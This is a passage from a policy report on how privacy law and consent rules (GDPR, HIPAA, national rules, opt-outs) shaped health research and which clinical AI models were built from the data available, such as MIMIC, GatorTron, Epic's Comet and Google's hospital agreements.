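Most of the evidence on delayed and abandoned health research is testimony. *Innovation and the GDPR*, a critical review by Martin and von Grafenstein from February 2026, found little systematic quantitative evidence on medical research but many accounts of obstruction. A Nordic rheumatology consortium wrote that over three years it had spent more time on GDPR compliance than on research. At a large German university hospital, researchers shared very little data, although they wanted to share datasets and politicians pressed them to. One Italian author claimed that strict local readings of the law were preventing most observational studies in Italy.

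At a public meeting in Ireland in November 2019, speakers said that hospitals had interpreted the same rules very differently and that some studies had stopped altogether, according to *What GDPR and the Health Research Regulations (HRRs) mean for Ireland*.

These accounts are credible descriptions of particular projects. But researchers whose approvals went smoothly rarely publish articles about it, so the accounts can't show what share of projects GDPR delayed or how many it ended.

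The Royal Irish Academy's announcement, which summarises a 2021 report by three networks of European academies, cites an estimate that GDPR affected more than 5,000 projects with the NIH in 2019. The Center for Data Innovation's *European Policymakers Should Foster Data Sharing for Health Research* (2021) gives the same figure as the number of health research collaborations between the United States and Europe that year, and says the restrictions "could hamper" their progress. The figure therefore seems to be a count of projects exposed to the rules, and isn't evidence that 5,000 projects stopped or slowed down.

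Surveys about AI have a similar weakness. Martin and von Grafenstein cite a 2024 survey by Bitkom, a German digital industry association, in which 52% of companies said GDPR obstructed their use of AI. When ZEW, a research institute, surveyed German information-economy firms the same year, 24% said GDPR hindered or prevented such use. Neither survey was about health care, and the gap between them shows how much the results depend on who is asked and how.

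A survey closer to clinical AI, *Landscape analysis of available European data sources amenable for machine learning*, estimated that only about 14% of medical-record databases were immediately willing to share data with a rare disease project. The sample was small, so the true figure could be anywhere from 6% to 28%. The survey also could not show how many would have agreed under a looser law.

### What studies with a comparison group found

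To measure GDPR's effect, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) explains that a suitable control group is hard to find because the law took effect across the EU on the same day and also binds foreign firms that handle Europeans' data.

Kao and Kang (2026), in *Data Privacy and Medical Innovation*, compared drug companies that had relied heavily on European trial sites before GDPR with companies that had relied on them less. After 2018, the companies that had relied heavily on European sites started fewer trials, enrolled fewer patients and used fewer sites. The UCLA Anderson Review's *Unintentionally, EU Data Protections Impede Development of New Medicines* reports a drop of about 18% in Phase II trials, the mid-sized trials that first look for signs that a drug works. Companies formed fewer new partnerships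 but worked slightly more with existing partners, which hurt young firms most. This pattern is consistent with GDPR making each new data-sharing contract expensive, so the study is probably the best evidence that GDPR itself reduced joint medical research.

*Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (Koski, 2025) found a larger effect. The study matched drug and biotechnology firms based in places that adopted strict privacy laws (the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea) with similar firms elsewhere, 90% of which were American. By the fourth year after the law took effect, the regulated firms spent about 39% less on research than expected from the comparison firms, and those with no foreign affiliates spent 63% less. Food, car and general industrial companies, which depend less on personal data, showed no such drop.

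The timing makes the 39% figure hard to accept at face value. When Koski compared only EU and American firms, almost nothing had changed by the second year, and the sharp fall came in the third, 2021. Koski suggests that *Schrems II* contributed. But 2021 was also the height of the pandemic, when investment in American vaccine makers and biotechnology companies surged. In this comparison, a boom confined to American drug research would look like a European decline, and a check on car makers can't rule it out.

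The Cato Institute's *How Data Localization Restrictions Hurt Health Care* compared trials begun in 2015–2017 with those begun in 2018–2019. NIH-funded trials fell by 47.5% in France, Germany, Italy and Britain and rose by 20.7% in the United States, while the total number of trials in the four European countries rose by 17.5%. The rise in total trials rules out a general decline in European research, so something specific to American collaboration seems to have changed. However, the later period begins almost five months before GDPR applied, and the think tank did not test explanations other than GDPR, such as a shift in the NIH's funding priorities.

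Finland provides the closest evidence on hospital records. In *European health regulations reduce registry-based research*, Brück, Sanmark and colleagues (2024) counted the permits granted for studies between 2014 and 2023 by Finnish university hospitals and, from 2020, the national data authority. They found no drop after GDPR, but by 2023 new permits for registry research were 46.9% below the earlier trend. They attribute the shortfall to the Secondary Use Act, a national law of 2020 that has parallels with the EU's later European Health Data Space. Other kinds of medical research showed no similar fall, which makes the pandemic a less likely explanation. The 46.9% figure assumes that permits would have kept rising in a straight line.

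None of these studies counted clinical AI models that developers gave up on or never tested abroad. The closest evidence is a patent study that Martin and von Grafenstein review. It found that EU companies shifted slightly towards AI methods that need less data, and that their total AI patenting fell by 1.1% after 2018. GDPR could plausibly have affected clinical AI, which needs the same records and contracts as other health research, but nobody has measured the effect.

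### How much of the delay is GDPR's fault

Defenders of GDPR can point out that it permits health research without consent, and that researchers regularly do such research. *Long-term cardiovascular prognosis of patients with type 1 diabetes after myocardial infarction* drew on Finnish hospital, cancer, prescription and death registries. The researchers contacted no patients and sought no consent, relying on GDPR's grounds of public interest and scientific research.

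Many of the worst obstacles come from national rules. Ireland's own Health Research Regulations of August 2018 required explicit consent unless researchers obtained a special declaration. The decline in Finland followed a national statute. Researchers who studied the German hospital thought Dutch and Austrian readings of GDPR seemed to support sharing better than the local one did. People interviewed for *Enablers and barriers to the secondary use of health data in Europe* said GDPR sometimes slowed and complicated projects, but researchers could still do the same work.

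German regulators did not issue guidelines on data transfers in medical research until September 2025, more than seven years after GDPR began to apply, according to Latham & Watkins' *New German Authority Guidelines Set Gold Standard for Data Transfers*.

The defence is right about consent, but it understates GDPR's role. National rules differ partly because GDPR lets countries add their own conditions. GDPR also combines broad principles with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A hospital lawyer who is unsure how to apply "appropriate safeguards" has a good reason to refuse, since refusing carries no fine. The transfer rules behind the trouble with American partners are also in GDPR itself, not in national law.

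### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to several of these rules in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposed definition of personal data, GDPR would not cover information held by an organisation that can't realistically identify the person, even if another organisation can. This resembles the judgment in *EDPS v SRB*, but that judgment depends on the circumstances of each case, whereas the new definition would be a general rule that applies to advertisers and data brokers as well as a hospital's research partners.

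The EU's data protection regulators objected in a joint opinion. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said the changes "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

The proposal would also define scientific research in GDPR for the first time, as Wyber (2026) explains in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*. The Commission's definition includes technological development and research with a commercial aim. The regulators' draft guidelines already accept both, so a company building a sepsis model would mainly gain legal certainty.

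On AI, the Commission would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train models. It would also add an exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. The exception would do little for clinical AI, because its developers use health data deliberately and would still need one of the existing exceptions.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports that the Council kept the existing definition instead of the Commission's new one and added standards for pseudonymisation. Its position would allow the use of sensitive data to train AI under new safeguards. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the journalist Tomas Rudl summed up the result as more AI training and less data protection.

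Negotiations between the institutions can't start until the European Parliament agrees on its own position, which it had not done when the Council announced its stance. *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament on GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules. On 17 November the changes were still plans, according to an article by Muna Turki on netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*. If the Council's definition prevails, *EDPS v SRB* will continue to govern coded files, and each developer will have to show that it can't identify the patients in the file it receives.

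## Which clinical AI systems were built from the data that could be obtained

A common explanation for today's clinical AI is that developers built what they could get data for. If so, developers without their own hospital should have clustered around the few datasets open to them, and those with private records should have built systems that the others couldn't. Both are true of models trained on patient records, but there are strong alternative explanations for which medical imaging systems were built.

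Data can be scarce because HIPAA or GDPR made it hard to share, because a hospital preferred to keep it, or because nobody paid to clean it up, so clustering doesn't show that the law was the cause.

### Models trained on patient records

*The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (Wornow, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 84 foundation models published before March 2023. A foundation model learns general patterns from a large body of data, and developers then adapt it to particular tasks. The review covered 50 language models and 34 models that worked from the sequence of events in a patient's history, but left out images.

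Of the 50 language models, 23 were trained mainly on clinical notes, almost all of them using a single database, MIMIC-III. It holds about two million notes that staff wrote between 2001 and 2012 in the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Another 24 models were trained mainly on biomedical publications, nearly always from the PubMed index, and the last three on general academic text. Journal abstracts need no permission under HIPAA, but they are written very differently from clinical notes. Even so, roughly half the language models were never tested on clinical text, which Wornow and colleagues call alarming.

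Three models trained on private hospital records, ehrBERT, UCSF-BERT and GatorTron, seemed to perform best. Developers generally published their language models for anyone to download, but not these three. Their performance fits the idea that data access held the other developers back, although GatorTron was also far larger than most of its rivals, which would have helped it whatever data it was trained on.

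The 34 history models drew on more varied sources. MIMIC-III was again the most popular public database, with fewer than 40,000 patients. Others used eICU, an intensive care database with 139,000 patients, or a British research database covering about 7% of UK patients. Some used insurance claims, which are more diverse than hospital records and much more numerous. MarketScan, a commercial collection of claims, covers 170 million people. But claims have less detail than hospital records, and can show that a hospital billed for a lactate test but not the result.

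Twenty-seven of the 34 systems learned mainly from structured codes for diagnoses, treatments and tests. Hospitals can de-identify codes more easily than any other part of the record, so privacy rules may have led developers to use them. Codes are also easier to process than notes, and in 2018 or 2019 that alone might have been enough reason for a small research group to choose them.

Few developers of history models had published their trained models. Wornow and colleagues attribute this to privacy concerns and hospitals' incompatible record systems. Even if every patient had consented, a model built for one hospital's codes would be of little use to another hospital that records the same illness differently.

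### How MIMIC became shareable

HIPAA allowed any American hospital to share de-identified records publicly, as Beth Israel did. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked with the hospital for years, with federal research money, to turn its intensive care records into a public resource. The review boards of both institutions approved the project and waived individual consent. The team removed the Safe Harbor identifiers from the tables, shifted the dates, and used software that searched the notes for names and other identifiers by matching dictionaries and text patterns.

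They also kept some control over who used the data. To get access, a researcher has to complete a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement not to identify patients or share the data. HIPAA requires neither step for de-identified records. The data is free, and a graduate student can usually get it without knowing anyone at the hospital.

HIPAA alone can't explain why a whole field trained on one hospital's notes, because hundreds of hospitals had notes and the same legal route to sharing them. They mostly lacked a research team with the funding and desire to de-identify the notes, and managers willing to accept some risk for no revenue. HIPAA did make sharing harder, because de-identifying free text is slow and software misses names. Without that burden, more hospitals might have shared their notes, but no study has estimated how many.

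MIMIC-III covers only adults and newborns in intensive care, so a woman who develops sepsis on an ordinary ward appears in it only if she becomes ill enough to be transferred there. Its records come from one hospital, include none from family doctors, and end eight years before COVID-19. Many developers used it to predict death in intensive care, but they could not use it to predict who would develop diabetes over the next decade.

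Developers have since gained access to broader data. MIMIC-IV adds emergency and general-ward patients and covers later years. In 2023, a Stanford group including Wornow released the coded records of 6,739 patients. The group also released a model of patient histories, trained on the records of 2.57 million patients, to address the shortage of published models of this kind. In Britain, researchers trained Foresight on records from across England and Delphi-2M on those of research volunteers.

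General-purpose language models had a larger effect, because a developer no longer needs two million notes to train software that summarises a discharge note. Wornow and colleagues excluded these models from their review, partly because they tended to do worse than specialised models on clinical tasks. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks after the review's cut-off date, and general models trained mostly on public text soon overtook the specialised ones on medical exams and many text tasks. *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* (Hughes, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Google launched MedGemma 2, an open model that can parse health records and medical literature.

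Forecasting what will happen to a patient is a different task from reading a record. A forecasting model has to learn from the records of many patients, including what happened to them later, and those records aren't on the internet. Access to records therefore still limits who can build which forecasting models.

### Why most authorized devices read images

Most of the AI devices that the FDA has authorized are for radiology. Of the 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024, 692 (76.6%) were for radiology, 91 for cardiology and 29 for neurology, according to *Study* (Hayes, 2025), a report on research by the Bern cardiologist George Siontis and colleagues. The FDA has since added several hundred more devices to the list.

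One explanation is that images are easy to de-identify. A chest X-ray shows no face, and software can remove the patient's details from the file's header. American hospitals have released several large collections on this basis. The National Institutes of Health published 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients in 2017. In 2019, Stanford released 224,316 from 65,240 patients, and the MIMIC team released about 377,000. A hospital in Alicante, Spain, contributed more than 160,000, so European privacy law did not rule out such releases.

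These collections had a large effect on academic research. Within weeks of the 2017 release, a Stanford group had used the images to train a model that the group described as better than radiologists at detecting pneumonia, and hundreds of papers followed. Companies use public X-rays too. Google's documentation for the first MedGemma, from 2025, lists MIMIC's chest X-rays among the model's training data. But Stanford's terms allow only non-commercial research, and a company seeking FDA authorization generally needs images from several hospitals whose equipment and patients it can document. The public collections therefore account for the large number of chest X-ray papers better than they account for the 692 devices.

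Ease of de-identification did not decide which systems were built. Pathology has lagged behind radiology, with very few authorized devices, even though a slide of prostate tissue shows nothing a stranger could recognise with its label covered. The main reason is that most laboratories still examined glass slides under a microscope and had no digital images to share. Programs that look for strokes and bleeding on head CT scans were among the first products of the recent boom, in 2018, although software can reconstruct a face from such scans.

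Four other explanations fit the evidence at least as well:

- **File formats.** Scanners from different manufacturers save images in a common format, DICOM, so a developer can combine images from ten hospitals with modest effort. The same blood test may have a different local code in each of those hospitals.
- **Labels.** A radiologist writes a report on nearly every scan. Software can search the report for "pneumonia" and attach the answer to the image, with some errors. Nobody writes a comparable verdict for each hour of a sepsis patient's stay.
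- **The clearance route.** Of the 903 devices, 877 went through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Only 22 came through the route for new types of device. A specialty with many authorized products offers many precedents, so an early lead tends to grow.
- **Payment.** Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, began paying extra for computer-aided reading of mammograms in the early 2000s. In 2020 it agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 per patient for one stroke-detection program. Most imaging AI still earns no separate fee, so payment explains particular products better than the whole pattern.

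The effects of the file format and of de-identification are hard to separate, because the standard header that lets developers combine images also lets software find the patient's name. Timing gives a clearer test, since the FDA approved the first software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, almost five years before hospitals had to comply with HIPAA's Privacy Rule. Radiology had digital images, specialists used to reading from screens, and a route to FDA approval before HIPAA's access rules could have steered developers towards it.

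The FDA's list is also unrepresentative of clinical AI as a whole. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. Hospitals have also used many models that predict sepsis or readmission without any FDA authorization. An imaging product is therefore much more likely to be on the list than a model that works from the health record, and radiology's share of clinical AI in use must be smaller than 76.6%.

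Ease of de-identification probably helped radiology AI, especially in universities. Digital files, existing labels and the 510(k) route better explain the devices on sale.

### Hospitals that trained on their own notes

A hospital system can use its own notes without asking another institution for them. The University of Florida and the chipmaker Nvidia built GatorTron from about 290 million notes on more than two million of the university's patients, dated 2011 to 2021 (Yang, Chen and colleagues, *A large language model for electronic health records*, 2022). With a review board's approval, the team used software to remove the Safe Harbor identifiers and then trained the model on some 82 billion words of clinical text, compared with about 18.5 billion words in MIMIC-III and PubMed combined.

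Wornow and colleagues listed GatorTron among the unreleased models, but the University of Florida and Nvidia have since put versions of it online. Outsiders can now inspect the model, and other hospitals can run it on their own notes, though the Florida notes used to train it remain private.

NYU Langone trained NYUTron on 7.25 million notes on 387,144 patients at its New York hospitals. With their review board's approval, the researchers used the text as it stood in the hospital's working records, without removing names. They did not publish the notes, but outside researchers can ask for a limited de-identified dataset, subject to ethical approval. Jiang, Liu and colleagues later tried to re-identify patients in scrubbed NYU Langone notes.

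The team adapted NYUTron to make five predictions, including readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, and whether an insurer would refuse to pay. Private access to data made the last of these possible. MIMIC-III doesn't record insurers' refusals, so a developer with only MIMIC-III could not have trained a model to predict them.

Working inside the hospital also let the researchers test NYUTron on live records, which can't be done with a downloaded dataset. Over 29,286 discharges, it flagged 2,692 (82%) of the 3,271 patients who came back within 30 days, and about one in five of its warnings was correct.

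HIPAA applied to the researchers in Florida and New York just as it did to the developers who relied on MIMIC-III, but these researchers worked for, or with, the data holder. A review board could approve their use of the notes without disclosing them to an outside company or university, or by disclosing them to one chosen partner. HIPAA contributes to this advantage by putting conditions on each disclosure, but the hospitals' freedom to choose their partners contributes more.

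### Epic's Cosmos models

A company that supplies record software to many hospitals can assemble far more data than any one of them. Epic, the largest American vendor, runs Cosmos, a database of de-identified records from more than 300 health systems that use its software. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes the three Comet models that Epic built from Cosmos with academic and industry partners. The paper reports that the training data contained 115 billion medical events from 8.5 billion encounters, covering about 118 million patients. That is roughly 3,000 times as many patients as in MIMIC-III.

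Comet represents each diagnosis, drug order, laboratory result and the passage of time as one or more tokens, and learns to predict the next token in a patient's history, much as a language model does with text. To estimate the chance that the woman with pneumonia will develop sepsis, a user could have the model continue her record 100 times. If sepsis appears within two days in 12 of the continuations, the estimated risk is 12%. This doesn't require training a separate sepsis model, and the same continuations can also be used to estimate her risk of kidney failure or readmission.

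Comet's developers used a known method for measuring how a model improves as its size and training data grow. They note that an earlier study of medical events had only a few hundred thousand patients, all from emergency medicine. A similar method produced a much broader system when a company with far more patient data used it. This is among the best evidence that data access shaped what developers built, although Epic's partners also brought computing power that few university groups have.

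The legal route to the data was de-identification, which a hospital can contract its vendor to do. Comet was trained on coded events and not on free-text notes, even though the participating hospitals hold both. De-identification is a likely reason, since removing names from billions of notes would be expensive and never quite complete. Another likely reason is that coded events are much shorter and so take less processing.

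Cosmos is mainly available to organisations that contribute data to it. Emory News' *Emory teams turn health data into research at EPIC Cosmos Datathon* (2026) describes clinicians, researchers and data scientists spending two days on studies using the data. Epic did not publish the Comet models for general download with the paper, so a researcher at a hospital that uses another vendor's software can't download one to test. Epic imposes this limit, since HIPAA doesn't restrict who may receive a model trained on de-identified records.

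### Google's contracts with hospitals

Google had no patients, so it needed agreements with hospitals to get health records. In 2018 Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, mostly at Google, published *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*. They used the records of 114,003 adults from two university hospital systems, in San Francisco and Chicago, including laboratory results, drugs and, from Chicago, free-text notes. Their models predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94. Google published the results but not the records or the trained models.

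The hospitals removed identifiers, but the University of Chicago kept the dates of care, so its file didn't meet the Safe Harbor test. The review boards approved the study, and Google signed an agreement that barred it from identifying patients.

Matt Dinerstein, who had been a patient in Chicago in 2015, sued Google and the university in June 2019. He argued that Google could identify patients by combining the dates with location data from people's phones. He also objected to the university's licence to use the resulting models, which he called payment for his records. HIPAA restricts the sale of PHI but gives patients no right to sue, so he relied mainly on Illinois contract, consumer and privacy law.

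A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2020. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2023 on the narrower ground that Dinerstein had no standing. He did not claim that Google had identified him or anyone else, so he had shown no concrete injury. The result partly reassured hospitals and technology companies, because patients will struggle to sue over a risk of identification. But the courts never made a final ruling on whether the transfer complied with HIPAA, and the dispute took four years and brought a good deal of bad publicity.

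Google used a different route with Ascension, a Catholic hospital chain, by acting as its business associate, which HIPAA permits without patients' consent. In November 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Ascension was giving Google the records of tens of millions of patients in 21 states, including names and birth dates, and had not told patients or doctors. HHS's civil rights office opened an inquiry.

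The two agreements led to different products. As a business associate, Google could use the named records to provide services to Ascension but not to build its own products. It developed a tool that let Ascension's clinicians search a patient's scattered records. The Chicago agreement covered fewer patients and excluded names, but it let Google use the records for research on prediction. Clinicians need to know whose record a search tool is showing, but a research model can be built without patients' names. HIPAA's categories closely match this difference, so the law probably affected what Google built in each case, as did what each hospital wanted. Only Ascension and Google could examine the search tool in use.

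### Records that patients send themselves

Hospitals could have refused any of the arrangements described so far, but they can't refuse a patient who asks for her own record, which is one of the two disclosures HIPAA requires. A company can therefore get records without a hospital's agreement by persuading patients to request them and pass them on.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and has since launched it across the United States. Users can connect medical records and health apps so the chatbot can compare a new test result with older ones or summarise what has changed since the last appointment, according to the company's description in Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected*. But Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School explains in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026) that sharing medical records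 with AI can expose people to new risks.

HIPAA usually stops protecting a record once it reaches such a service, because a company working for the patient is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. Older HHS guidance, *Personal Health Records and the HIPAA Privacy Rule*, already explained that the rule governs how a hospital's data enters an outside company's health record service, but not what the company does with it afterwards. A column in MedCity News (2026) warns users that their protection then comes from the company's privacy policy and terms of service.

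Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group unrelated to the software vendor Epic, called this loss of protection "dangerous". In EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026), she argues that OpenAI can change its terms whenever it likes and can ultimately do what it wants with the data. She is right about the terms, but her claim about the data goes too far because some other laws apply. Under the Federal Trade Commission's statement on its breach rule, *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021), an app that discloses health information without the user's authorization has committed a breach and must report it or face penalties. The commission first enforced the rule in 2023, against the prescription discount company GoodRx.

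OpenAI promised at the launch that it would not train its foundation models on conversations in ChatGPT Health. If it keeps this promise, the patient-directed route supplies records for a model to process one person at a time, but no training data. This route has made a new kind of product possible, but the large prediction models were all trained on records that institutions supplied.

### What the November 2026 access rule changes

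HHS finalised a rule in November 2026 that gives patients faster access to their health data. The rule was published on 19 November and takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's procedural review, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Hospitals have until 19 July 2027 to comply, according to HIPAA Path's *HIPAA's 15-Day Access Rule Is an Operational Test*.

A hospital will have to answer a patient's access request within 15 calendar days instead of 30. It may still extend the deadline once by 30 days, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026), so the longest lawful wait falls from 60 days to 45. The rule also provides for free transfers to a "personal health application", an app that the patient directs and no covered entity or business associate manages. It defines the electronic health record broadly enough to include imaging, laboratory and billing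 data.

Patients' right of access now explicitly includes having their records sent to such an app, if the hospital can produce the record in the form the app needs. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) notes that the rule distinguishes apps that mainly serve the patient from products that act for a health care organisation. One technology company may offer both, so the hospital will have to work out which product a request comes from.

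The rule gives developers no right to request records for themselves, and it creates no new permission for research or training. It also does little to make a full history easier to collect. Kristen Valdes, who runs the health data company b.well, told a conference that she has had to use more than 40 patient portals for her daughter, who has a rare disease. Many ran the same software at different institutions, but each needed its own account. Valdes wants one verified identity that works everywhere. Until something like it exists, an assistant will often have only part of a patient's record, and the missing part could include an important allergy or drug interaction.

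### How strongly the evidence points to access rules

The ratings below concern the effect of the law itself. A hospital's or vendor's choice not to share its records counts as a separate cause, even when HIPAA made that choice easier.

| What developers built | How they got the data | Evidence that access rules mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Language models for clinical notes, to early 2023 | MIMIC-III, free to approved users; PubMed | Moderate. Developers clearly followed the available data, but HIPAA let other hospitals share notes too |
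| History models built outside hospitals | MIMIC-III, eICU, British research records, insurance claims | Moderate. Privacy rules favour coded data, but so do cost and convenience |
| Software that reads scans | Public X-ray collections; agreements with hospitals | Weak for products, moderate for academic work. File formats, labels and the 510(k) route explain much of the lead |
| GatorTron and NYUTron | The hospitals' own notes, with review board approval | Moderate. HIPAA makes internal use easier, but control of the notes mattered more |
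| Comet | De-identified records pooled by Epic | Moderate. De-identification made the pool lawful and may explain the lack of notes; Epic's market position made it large |
| Google's prediction models | Records from two university hospital systems, with dates kept | Moderate. The rules affected the form of the data, but Google still needed willing hospitals |
| Google's search tool for Ascension | Named records, as a business associate | Fairly strong. The legal route allowed services to Ascension and ruled out Google's own products |
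| Assistants that read a user's own record | The patient's request | Strong. Hospitals must comply with it, though the law doesn't ensure a complete record |

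## How consent and opt-out rules change who is in the data

Depending on the legal route, a hospital that agrees to share its records may need to ask each patient first, may have to leave out patients who object, or may be able to share everyone's records without doing either. If the patients left out differ from those included, a model can learn a misleading pattern or score better in testing than it will on the wards.

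Under opt-in consent, a record is included only if the patient agrees. The consent can cover one study or, if it is broad, future studies in a stated field. Under an opt-out, the record is included unless the patient objects. Under a waiver, nobody has to ask the patient. A review board can also combine a waiver with an opt-out. *Ethical and regulatory issues of pragmatic cluster randomized trials* suggests that this combination would probably keep the study population representative.

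| Arrangement | Who has to act | Who is missing from the data | What the patient controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in for one study | Every patient who takes part | Patients who refuse, never reply or can't be reached | Each use of the record |
| Broad consent | Every patient who takes part, once | The same patients, from every later study | The field of research, but not each project |
| Opt-out | Only patients who object | Patients who object and know how to | A whole category of uses, all or nothing |
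| Waiver | A review board | Nobody, as far as consent goes | Nothing directly |

### How uneven consent inflates a test result

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 700 in group A and 300 in group B. It asks all of them for consent, and 80% of A and 40% of B agree. The data then covers 560 patients from A and 120 from B, so B's share of the data is only 17.6%, compared with 30% of the hospital's patients.

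A model finds 90% of the cases in group A and 70% of the cases in group B, and the disease is equally common in both. Group A makes up 70% of the hospital's patients but 82.4% of those who consented. The model's sensitivity is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% = 84% across the whole hospital, and 0.824 × 90% + 0.176 × 70% = 86.5% among the patients who consented. Testing only on consenting patients therefore overstates its sensitivity by 2.5 percentage points, even though the testers made no mistake.

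Testers who know the hospital's real mix of the two groups can correct for this by counting each record from B 2.5 times (300/120) and each record from A 1.25 times (700/560), which brings the figure back to 84%. But if one patient in ten has the disease, the data contains only 12 cases from B, and each missed case lowers the measured sensitivity for B by about eight points. The correction also assumes that the patients in B who agreed resemble those who didn't. If the sickest patients in B never returned the form, weighting by group can't correct for their absence.

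### What happened when researchers asked

The best-known American study is Armstrong and colleagues' *Potential impact of the HIPAA privacy rule on data collection* (2005), which followed a University of Michigan registry of patients with heart attacks and related emergencies. Before HIPAA's privacy rule applied, staff telephoned patients six months after their illness and asked for verbal consent. Once it applied, staff needed written consent before they could call. Participation fell from 96% to 34%, as Pierson recounts in *Potential Adverse Impact of HIPAA on Clinical Research*. The patients who sent back the form were older, more often married and less likely to have died within six months, so a model trained on their data would have been trained on too few deaths.

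Patients had to agree in both periods, so the study compares two kinds of opt-in. It measures the effect of requiring a signed form more than that of requiring consent. The study also concerned interviews, whereas researchers who need only existing records can seek a waiver.

The method of asking matters in other studies too. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (De Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies that reused routine health records. In the 13 that used only opt-in, 84% of 72,418 people agreed, but the rate in individual studies ranged from 18.6% to 99%. The average consent rate was 56.5% when researchers asked by post, 85.5% when they asked verbally, and 90.3% when they asked as part of registration or intake.

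Broad consent also had a higher rate than consent for a single study, at 90.1% against 79.2%. But researchers in the four broad-consent studies mostly asked people during a hospital visit or at intake, while those in eight of the ten single-study ones wrote to them, so the difference may have little to do with how broad the consent was.

Only one study in the review compared opt-in with opt-out directly. Researchers in South Australia randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to one or the other when asking to link their babies' vaccination and hospital records. In the opt-in group, 21% agreed, while 4.4% of the opt-out group refused, leaving 95.6% in. So roughly three-quarters of the mothers would neither have agreed nor objected, and the default determined whether their babies' records could be linked. Mothers with a university education were more than three times as likely to opt in as those who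 had left school by about 16, but the researchers found no significant difference by education or income in the opt-out group.

It is hard to predict who will be missing. In the review by De Man and colleagues, only one of the four studies that tested for a sex difference found one, though they conclude that people who opt in are more often male. People who agreed were older than the rest in one study, younger in two and about the same age in three. Kho and colleagues' earlier review of 17 studies, published in the *BMJ* in 2009, also found differences between participants and non-participants, but in no consistent direction. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction.

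A registry with a high consent rate can still underrepresent the sickest patients. In a New Zealand breast cancer registry, about 90% of women with invasive cancer consented. The cancer had spread to other organs in 13% of those who didn't consent, compared with 3% of those who did, so the women who didn't consent accounted for about a third of such cases. Some of them may never have been offered the form, perhaps because they were too ill, but a model trained on the registry would lack their records either way.

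### UK Biobank's healthy volunteers

UK Biobank, a research collection of health records, blood samples and scans, is made up of volunteers. Between 2006 and 2010 it invited about 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and about 500,000 (5.5%) joined. Fry and colleagues compared these volunteers with the general population in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 2017. The volunteers lived in less deprived areas and were less likely to smoke or be obese. At ages 70 to 74, their death rates were lower than those of the general population, by 46% for men and 56% for women.

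Volunteers had to travel to an assessment centre, answer questions and give blood, so consent to the use of records explains only part of the low uptake. Volunteer bias distorts some findings less than others. Smoking can raise the risk of lung cancer by a similar factor among healthy volunteers and everyone else, even if the volunteers' cancer rate is too low to represent the country's. To estimate that a patient has a 4% chance of a heart attack, however, a model must be based on an accurate rate.

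This concern has arisen in practice with Delphi-2M, the model of disease histories trained on UK Biobank. Shmatko and colleagues, who developed it, reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it had learned biases from its training data. They also tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark, whose national registers don't depend on volunteers, and it ranked people's risks somewhat less accurately there. The change of country and health system alone could explain that drop.

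### Opt-outs in England

England relies on opt-outs for much of its research on patient records. The National Data Opt-Out covers research and planning, with exceptions, and a separate GP opt-out covers data leaving a patient's family practice. The national opt-out rate was 5.62% on 31 May 2026, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. *GPDOO numbers* (2026), by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, cites a GP opt-out rate of 3.3%, about two million people, from March 2025 figures. The two rates can't simply be added because some patients have both opt-outs, as *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* points out.

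Where the national opt-out applied, NHS Digital, then the health service's data agency, removed the full records of patients who had opted out before releasing a dataset. It told the recipient how many patients it had removed and forbade attempts to identify them. Some collections follow different rules. The pandemic collection of GP records, later used for the disputed Foresight model, honoured the GP opt-out but not the national one.

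Nearly half of the national opt-outs date from 2021, when the government announced a central database of coded GP records. Using published NHS counts, Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) found in *NHS national data opt-outs* that 1.34 million people opted out in June 2021 alone, which raised the opt-out rate from 2.77% to 4.97%. The rate doubled to 6% among people in their forties but reached only 1.4% among children under ten. It ranged from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham, with no clear link to deprivation.

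At these rates, opt-outs probably have little effect on an overall test result. In the earlier example, if 11% of group B opts out (about Oldham's rate) and 3.3% of group A does, the combined rate is roughly the national average. B's share of the data then falls from 30% to 28.3%, and measured sensitivity rises from 84% to 84.3%.

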